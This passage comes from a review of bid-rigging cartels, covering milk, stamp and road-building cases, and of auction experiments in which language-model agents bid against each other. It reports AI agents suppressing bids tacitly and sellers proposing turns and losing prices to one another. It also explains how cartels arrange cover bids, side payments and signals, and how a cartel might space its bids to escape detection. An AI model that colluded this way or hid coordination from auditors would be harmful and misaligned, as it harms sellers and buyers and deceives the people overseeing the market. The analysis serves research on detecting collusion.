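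Trivedi and colleagues measured the total value the auctions created rather than the seller's revenue, but less shading should mean a higher price for an item of similar value. Their bidders had similar ability to do the work. Firms' costs might be similar or very different whether or not they use the same bidding model. A seller could therefore gain from bidders' similar costs or abilities while losing a little from their similar bidding errors.

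Using different models may not be enough to prevent bid suppression. Lee ran a posted-price experiment with four sellers that used inexpensive models from four providers. Across all the combinations tested, markets with a mix of models were not significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Only the market in which every seller used a different model had significantly lower profits than the average single-model market. This is weak evidence about auctions because the sellers posted prices instead of bidding.

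### Shared bidding software in real markets

The available field evidence concerns bidding software that is not built on language models. In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) studied large batteries that sell power in Australia's electricity market. The market runs an auction every five minutes and pays all successful suppliers in a region the same price. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, control about two thirds of the battery capacity that Eschenbaum could link to a software provider.

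Batteries in the same region made more similar offers if they used the same provider. After July 2025, when the market operator began to publish more information about stored energy, the average correlation in offer price levels was 0.37 for batteries with the same provider and 0.23 for batteries with different providers. For the timing of changes to offers, the figures were 0.35 and less than 0.04.

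These correlations are much larger than those between copies of a language model, but they do not show that the software coordinated rivals' offers. If a provider forecasts an evening shortage, each of its customers has a reason to ask for a higher price, even if the software maximises only that customer's profit. The correlations also include reactions to public information, which Xu and colleagues would have removed.

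Eschenbaum therefore recalculated auction results as if a battery had offered more of its power at the market price. In the evening peak, some batteries held back power that their owners could have sold at a profit. The extra sales would have lowered the market price and reduced the profits of other owners who used the same software. The offers were consistent with software that gave those rivals' profits nearly as much weight as the owner's own. This pattern appeared only where one provider's share of the battery capacity near the market price exceeded about 30%. Eschenbaum estimates that it cost consumers $5.5 million a year.

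This loss came from inflated offers, not just from offers that moved together. It shows that a shared supplier of bidding software can matter even when the firms have separate owners. It does not establish that separate copies of a language model would hold back to benefit each other.

An advertising agency that represents rival advertisers can reduce competition between them, as Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2017) show in a theoretical study, *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*. In *From Mad Men to Maths Men*, Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021) used data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions to study advertisers that bid through a small number of intermediaries. They estimate that the average rise in concentration linked to these intermediaries reduced the platform's revenue by about 11%.

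An agency in this position would not need its clients to bid alike. In the model in *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), clients do better than they would by bidding independently if only the one with the highest value competes against outsiders and the others abstain. This requires someone who can compare the clients' values and control their bids, and two firms that merely use the same language model have no such common operator.

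## How human bidding cartels work, and how the agents compare

Rival firms that have no common operator can set one up. For at least 15 years, a group of stamp dealers sent their bids to a human agent before auctions in New York, and the agent worked out which of them would bid in public. Road builders in a Swiss canton decided this among themselves at weekly meetings. Investigators later obtained detailed records of both cartels, so we know how much the members had to arrange before they could stop competing.

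### The problems a cartel has to solve

Suppliers who want to rig a series of tenders have to decide who wins each one and compensate the losers, usually with money or a later contract. They also need to detect cheating by members and make it unprofitable. Even a loyal group can fail if an outside firm undercuts it or someone reports it to the authorities.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. In a review of earlier research, Villamil and Kertész note that a small group can agree more easily but is more exposed to outsiders, while a large group has more members to satisfy and more people who might reveal it. Historically, new entrants and failed renegotiations have threatened cartels more than secret cheating has. Experiments with bidding agents rarely include either threat, because the same few agents usually take part throughout.

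### Cartels that can pay their members and cartels that can't

*Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) distinguishes strong cartels from weak ones. Members of a strong cartel can pay each other and keep new firms out. Members of a weak cartel cannot pay each other, so they have trouble finding out which of them should win.

Suppose two suppliers want to rig one job for which the buyer will pay up to $1. Each knows only its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1. They would earn the most if the lower-cost supplier did the job, but each would understate its cost to win, so they may as well draw lots. McAfee and McMillan show that a weak cartel can do no better than have its members submit identical bids, so the winner is chosen at random. Rotation also gives each member an equal share regardless of cost.

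A strong cartel can hold its own auction for the right to win. *A Study of Collusion in First-Price Auctions* (Pesendorfer, 2000) describes a version in which the member with the highest bid wins and the losers share the money. If the two suppliers have costs of 20 and 60 cents, the right to sell at $1 is worth 80 cents to the first and 40 to the second. In equilibrium, each bids a third of what the right is worth to it. The first supplier wins with a bid of about 27 cents, pays this to the second and keeps about 53. Together they make 80 cents, compared with an average of 60 if they had tossed a coin. A supplier that exaggerates what the right is worth to it has to pay more if it wins, so the bids reveal who has the lower cost.

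Side payments also create evidence for prosecutors. Pesendorfer shows that a cartel can do nearly as well without them if it has many contracts to share out. Each member ranks the contracts by what they would cost it to supply, cheapest first. The member who ranks a contract highest gets it, and a coin toss settles ties. Putting an expensive contract first would push a cheaper one down the list, so each member does best to rank them honestly.

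With two suppliers, m contracts and the same range of costs as before, the average cost of supplying a contract under this scheme is:

1/3 + 1/(6m)

This average is 50 cents with one contract, about 42 cents with two and 35 cents with ten. The lowest possible is 33 cents. The scheme depends on each supplier having lower costs on some contracts than on others. If one supplier had lower costs on every contract, the rankings would not show it.

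The two GPT-4 agents bidding for a $1 item did not face this problem, one of the hardest for a human cartel, because the item was worth the same to both. They could have maximized their joint profit by taking turns or by making identical low bids, without exchanging any information about values.

### School milk in Florida and Texas

Pesendorfer compared two cartels that rigged first-price procurement auctions for school milk in the 1980s. Ten firms in Florida and seven in Texas pleaded guilty. The Florida indictments describe payments to firms that submitted rigged bids, while Pesendorfer found no legal evidence of payments in Texas.

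Members' shares of the contracts varied widely in Florida but stayed almost constant in Texas. One Florida firm won 33% in 1982, 1% in 1983 and 19% in 1984. A firm there that could expect a payment did not need a steady supply of contracts. The firm that already supplied a school district kept the contract 79% of the time in Texas, compared with 41% in Florida. When a Texas member lost a district to another member, it usually gained a different one in the same year.

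The cartel members shared the market across many Texas school districts at once, so they did not need to take turns winning in each one. An observer looking for alternating winners in a single district would have found little evidence of them.

The auctions also made cheating easy to catch. Officials announced all bids on the day they opened them, and the districts held their auctions on different dates between April and July. A dairy that undercut another could face retaliation at the next auction that season. Each contract was small, so a dairy could not gain much by cheating once.

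Neither cartel included every dairy, and outsiders won roughly a fifth of the contracts. Pesendorfer did not estimate how much the cartels added to prices. For Texas, Caoui (2021), in *A Study of Umbrella Damages from Bid-Rigging*, estimates that prices were 1.6% to 6.4% too high even when the largest outside firm won. That firm only had to learn from past results that it could win with higher bids, without joining the cartel or even knowing about it. The extra cost per contract was at least 35% of the extra cost when the cartel won. For the Ohio dairies described earlier, *Assessment of Collusion Damages in First Price Auctions* puts the damage at around 7%.

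A similar spillover could occur if language-model agents suppress their bids in a first-price auction, because a human rival would notice that lower bids now win. Nobody appears to have measured this. The spillover would not arise in a second-price auction, where a bidder's best bid does not depend on its rivals' bids.

### The stamp dealers' side auction

*A Study of the Internal Organization of a Bidding Cartel* (Asker, 2010) is based on a full year of a cartel's own records. Eleven wholesale dealers in collectible stamps held a private sealed-bid auction before each public one, and employed a New York taxi and limousine driver to collect the bids. The dealer with the highest private bid on a lot won the right to own it. The driver or another agent then usually bid for that dealer in the public auction, up to the amount of the private bid.

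If the ring won the lot, the winner paid the dealers whose private bids had been above the public price. Asker gives the example of a lot that the ring bought for $6,750 in June 1997:

| Dealer | Private bid | Side payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $9,000 | pays $625.00 |
| G | $8,000 | receives $437.50 |
| B | $7,500 | receives $187.50 |
| J | $5,100 | none |

The dealers calculated the payments in steps. Dealer B had bid $750 more than the public price. A kept half of this, and B and G split the rest. G had bid $500 more than B, so A kept half of that and gave G the other half. J had bid less than the public price and received nothing.

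This scheme encouraged dealers to overbid, because a higher private bid could bring a larger payment even if it lost. Asker estimates that a dealer who valued a typical lot at $800 would bid $877 in the private auction. The highest private bid became the ring's limit in the public auction, so the ring sometimes paid more than a lot was worth to it. It earned an estimated 72% of the profit that a perfectly organised cartel could have made.

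On lots that the ring won, sellers still received about 96% of the competitive price on average. Only 27% of these lots sold below the competitive price, by an average of 17%. Outside bidders probably lost at least as much as sellers did, because the ring's exaggerated bids either raised the prices they paid or won lots they would otherwise have bought.

Cheating seems to have been rare, partly because the ring's agent handled the public bidding. The members expelled two dealers in the early years, one of them for caring only about side payments. They also stayed away from an auction house that had become suspicious. The ring collapsed in 1997, after a dealer outside it alerted the authorities. Three state attorneys general sued in 2001, and Insurance Journal (2004) reported the settlements. *New York v. Feldman* (2020), a case summary from the National Association of Attorneys General, notes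 that the states sought restitution for everyone the scheme had injured.

### Road building in Ticino

The road builders of Ticino, in southern Switzerland, made no side payments but organised themselves even more thoroughly. In *Swimming in Dark Water*, Imhof, Madies and Huber (2026) describe how 17 firms rigged almost every road contract in the canton from January 1999 to March 2005. The members signed a 13-article agreement they called the convention.

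Cartel members had to attend weekly meetings and announce every public tender, along with every private job worth more than 20,000 Swiss francs. Workload was normally the main criterion for choosing the winner, followed by distance from the site. They kept a running total of the work each firm had won and settled disputes by vote.

Other rules dealt with firms that might abandon the scheme. A firm that declined its turn without a good reason had to wait four weeks before it could claim work again. A firm that left the cartel had to keep supporting the others until each had won as much work as it had. The second rule restrained recent winners, which have the most to gain by breaking a rotation.

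The members' strongest means of punishing cheating was their control of asphalt. Builders have to lay asphalt within about an hour and a half of mixing, so they need a plant nearby. Twelve of the firms together controlled 60% to 80% of the local supply, and the convention banned sales to outsiders. A firm that cheated risked losing the asphalt it needed to do the work, a much harsher penalty than a few rounds of low prices.

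Imhof and colleagues estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45% across all offers, including cover bids. For the lowest offers, which set what the buyer paid, their estimates range from 56% to 92%. These numbers are uncertain because the comparison relies on only 40 competitive tenders from the 13 months after the cartel broke up. The 56% estimate, for example, has a 95% range of roughly 13% to 114%. If firms were competing unusually hard for work just after the breakup, prices in those months would be below the normal competitive level, and the estimates would overstate the cartel's effect.

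The canton's engineers did not notice the overcharge, probably because they based their cost estimates on earlier offers. Once the cartel ended, the lowest offers fell to about 30 percentage points below the engineers' estimates. A seller who judged language-model bidders only by the prices they had previously paid could make the same mistake.

### Traces in the bids

Members who work out their cover bids from an agreed winning price tend to place them close together. A simple measure of the spread is the standard deviation of the offers divided by their average. It is about 11% for offers of 100, 110 and 125, but only 1.5% for offers of 100, 102 and 103. A spread as small as the second could be a sign that the firms did not calculate their offers independently.

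A gap below the cover bids can be another sign. Suppose four firms offer 100, 106, 107 and 108. The winning offer is 6 below the next one, while the losing offers are only 1 apart. A cartel may leave such a gap so that a designated loser doesn't win by accident.

A cartel's losing bids may also not reflect its members' costs. Porter and Zona (1992), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, studied highway contracts on Long Island in the early 1980s. Before an auction, ring members met to choose a serious bidder and set its bid, and other members then often submitted higher, phony bids. Outside firms' bids, and the ranking of those bids, were related to measures of cost such as how much work a firm already had, so Porter and Zona could look for collusion by comparing ring members with outside firms.

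The Ticino cartel made this kind of test much harder. Every member had to prepare a complete offer and be able to justify the price of each item in a cover bid. The members also avoided bidding identical amounts. Firms farther from a site tended to rank lower, as they would have under competition.

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, derived two tests from conditions that competitive bids should meet. The first condition is that, after allowing for costs, one firm's bid should not help to predict another's. The second is that firms should respond to costs in the same way. When Imhof and colleagues applied both tests to the cartel period, only 17 of 103 pairs of firms failed the first and 34 failed the second. After the cartel ended, 14 of 26 pairs failed the second test, a higher proportion than while the cartel was operating. The later sample is small,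 but the second test did not distinguish the two periods.

A simple search for turn-taking would not have worked well either. Imhof and colleagues trained a program to tell the winner from the runner-up. It was right about 70% of the time when it used distance and workload, but only 55% when it used the time since a firm's last win, its past revenue and the number of cover bids it had submitted. They conclude that costs mattered more than rotation. The two are not completely separate, since a firm's workload also reflects how much it has recently won, and the convention itself refers to "rotation quotas".

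According to Imhof and colleagues, simple measures of the spread between offers would probably have exposed the cartel. Its members had copied the order of competitive offers, but offers in the right order can still be too close together. A cartel that knew about this check could presumably space its cover bids more widely, since they are meant to lose.

These methods need care when the bidders are language models. In the $1 auction, two competing agents should both bid close to $1, so a small spread is normal. Even when values differ, copies of the same model may make similar errors without coordinating. The methods work better in auctions where each bidder has its own value or cost and the auctioneer can estimate how far apart competitive bids should be.

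### Suspected cover bidding in the Philippines

Investigators can't measure the spread when the records leave out the amounts of losing bids, but they can still look for recurrent losers. Villamil and Kertész did this for Philippine public works contracts, which they divided into 564 markets, each covering one district office during one term of Congress. In 407 of these markets, they found a total of 8,728 cases in which one firm won unusually often when a particular competitor also bid.

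In the simplest markets, each recurrent loser usually lost repeatedly to only one firm. In the most interconnected markets, several firms often won against a larger group that rarely won. The second pattern would fit a cartel in which several designated winners share the same supporting bidders, but it would also fit a market with a few efficient firms and many weak ones.

Some outside evidence points towards collusion. In an earlier World Bank investigation of Philippine road contracts, witnesses described prearranged winners and payments to losing bidders. Officials had also referred three district offices for suspected bid rigging, and two of them were among the 12 offices where the suspicious pairs appeared in the largest share of tenders in 2023–2025.

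Even so, this pattern suggests a cartel but doesn't prove one. Villamil and Kertész limited the expected share of false findings to 5%, but that limit only accounts for patterns that arise by chance, not those caused by lasting differences in cost. They recommend using the results to decide where to look for further evidence.

### People who could not talk

All the proven cartels relied on communication, so laboratory bidders who cannot talk are a fairer comparison for agents that cannot exchange messages. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk had students bid for two items in a series of up to 25 ascending auctions against the same opponents. The students could see each other's bids but had no other way to communicate. The researchers called a group collusive if its average price was less than half the competitive prediction.

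When owning both items brought no bonus, 3 of 30 pairs without experience colluded, compared with 10 of 18 pairs who had taken part in an earlier session. Experience with only one opponent seemed to help bidders collude the most. Of the 12 pairs whose members had both come from two-bidder auctions, 7 colluded.

No group of five bidders colluded, with or without experience. In the auctions with no bonus, their average price was within 2% of the competitive prediction. Larger groups had less to gain from restraint, and they also needed more people to recognise the same opportunity.

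Pairs that colluded often used their opening bids to show which item they wanted. In collusive pairs with no bonus for owning both items, 77% of bidders did this in at least three quarters of the rounds, compared with 20% in competitive pairs. With a moderate bonus, 5 of 16 inexperienced pairs colluded, but with a larger bonus none of the 16 did, although taking turns would in theory have been even more profitable.

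Some bidders also appeared to punish rivals. Without the bonus, 30% of bidders bid more than an item was worth to them in two or more rounds. In 83% of cases, this followed a rival's bids above $5 in laboratory money on both items, which Kwasnica and Sherstyuk treated as a breach of collusion. But bids above $5 are also normal in a competitive auction, so this is weak evidence of punishment.

GPT-4's results fall between those of the collusive and competitive human pairs. Experienced students with no bonus paid an average of 36% less than the competitive prediction, counting both kinds of pair. The GPT-4 agents paid 23% less with the low-bid text and about 1% less with the high-bid text. By Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's standard, an average reduction of 23% would be too small to count as collusive. The comparison is rough, because the agents submitted sealed bids for a single item with a known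 value and played 300 rounds. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents would bid lower if they carried their notes from one long auction into another, as the students did with their experience.

Communication makes collusion much easier for people. *Collusion through communication in auctions* reports laboratory experiments with one-off first-price and second-price auctions in which bidders could talk beforehand. Talking had large effects on the results, even though promises were not binding and a one-off auction has no later round in which to punish a broken promise.

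### Cartels and agents side by side

Price effects are hard to compare because the bidders faced different amounts of outside competition. GPT-4 agents with the low-bid text cost the seller a larger share of the competitive price than the stamp ring did, but the agents faced no outsiders, while the ring had to beat outsiders who won almost two thirds of the lots. If a third bidder had regularly offered 90 cents for the $1 item, two agents bidding 77 cents would never have won. The Ticino cartel, which had almost no outside competition, raised prices far more than either the stamp ring or the milk cartels.

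Documented cartels may also be atypical. Imhof and colleagues cite estimates that authorities catch and convict 10% to 20% of cartels a year. At 15% a year, fewer than one in ten would avoid conviction for 15 years. The researchers also cite a survey of 1,517 estimates of how much cartels of all kinds raised prices, with a median of 23%.

In the table, "measured" means an experiment recorded the behaviour in an auction. "Suggested" means the evidence has another plausible explanation or concerns only what agents proposed. "Untested" means there appears to be no published test with language models in an auction.

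| | Human cartels | Agents without messages | Agents with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Weekly meetings in Ticino, private bids in the stamp ring | Untested: signals hidden in bids | Measured: sellers discussed prices and turns in double auctions |
| Choice of winner | Workload and distance in Ticino, a private auction among stamp dealers | Untested: turn-taking in a first-price auction | Suggested: sellers proposed turns, but nobody recorded whether they took them |
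| Side payments | Used in Florida and the stamp ring, not in Ticino | Untested | Untested |
| Cover bids | Compulsory in Ticino, common on Long Island | Untested | Suggested: sellers assigned losing prices to each other |
| Punishment | Threatened loss of asphalt in Ticino, expulsion from the stamp ring | Untested: no forced breach in an auction | Untested: no forced breach in an auction |
| Speed | Student pairs who could not talk colluded more often after an earlier session | Measured: low bids within 300 rounds | Measured: asking prices stayed higher over 30 rounds |
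| Number of bidders | 7 to 17 firms in the milk, stamp and road cartels, only pairs in the laboratory without talk | Suggested: less restraint in larger groups | Measured: asking prices became more alike among five sellers |
| Price effect | About 4% on lots the stamp ring won, 45% or more in Ticino | Measured: the seller lost 23% or 1%, depending on the instructions | Suggested: prices about 3% higher in one double auction, with overlapping error ranges |
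| Legal exposure | Fines, prison and claims for damages | Untested: no explicit agreement to prosecute | Untested: messages could be evidence of an agreement |

Bid-rigging offences require an agreement, which tacit coordination lacks. In a Florida milk case that Pesendorfer quotes, prosecutors alleged a "continuing agreement, understanding, and concert of action", and bidders for school milk had to sign a statement that they had made no such agreement. Across the milk cases in 14 states, courts convicted 45 companies and 49 people. Among agents, a message that names the next winner could be evidence of an agreement, though prosecutors would still have to connect it to the firms behind the agents. Bids can also carry messages. In 1997, according to Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, the US communications regulator fined the phone company Mercury PCS $650,000 for using the last digits of its bids to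 reveal its strategy to rivals.
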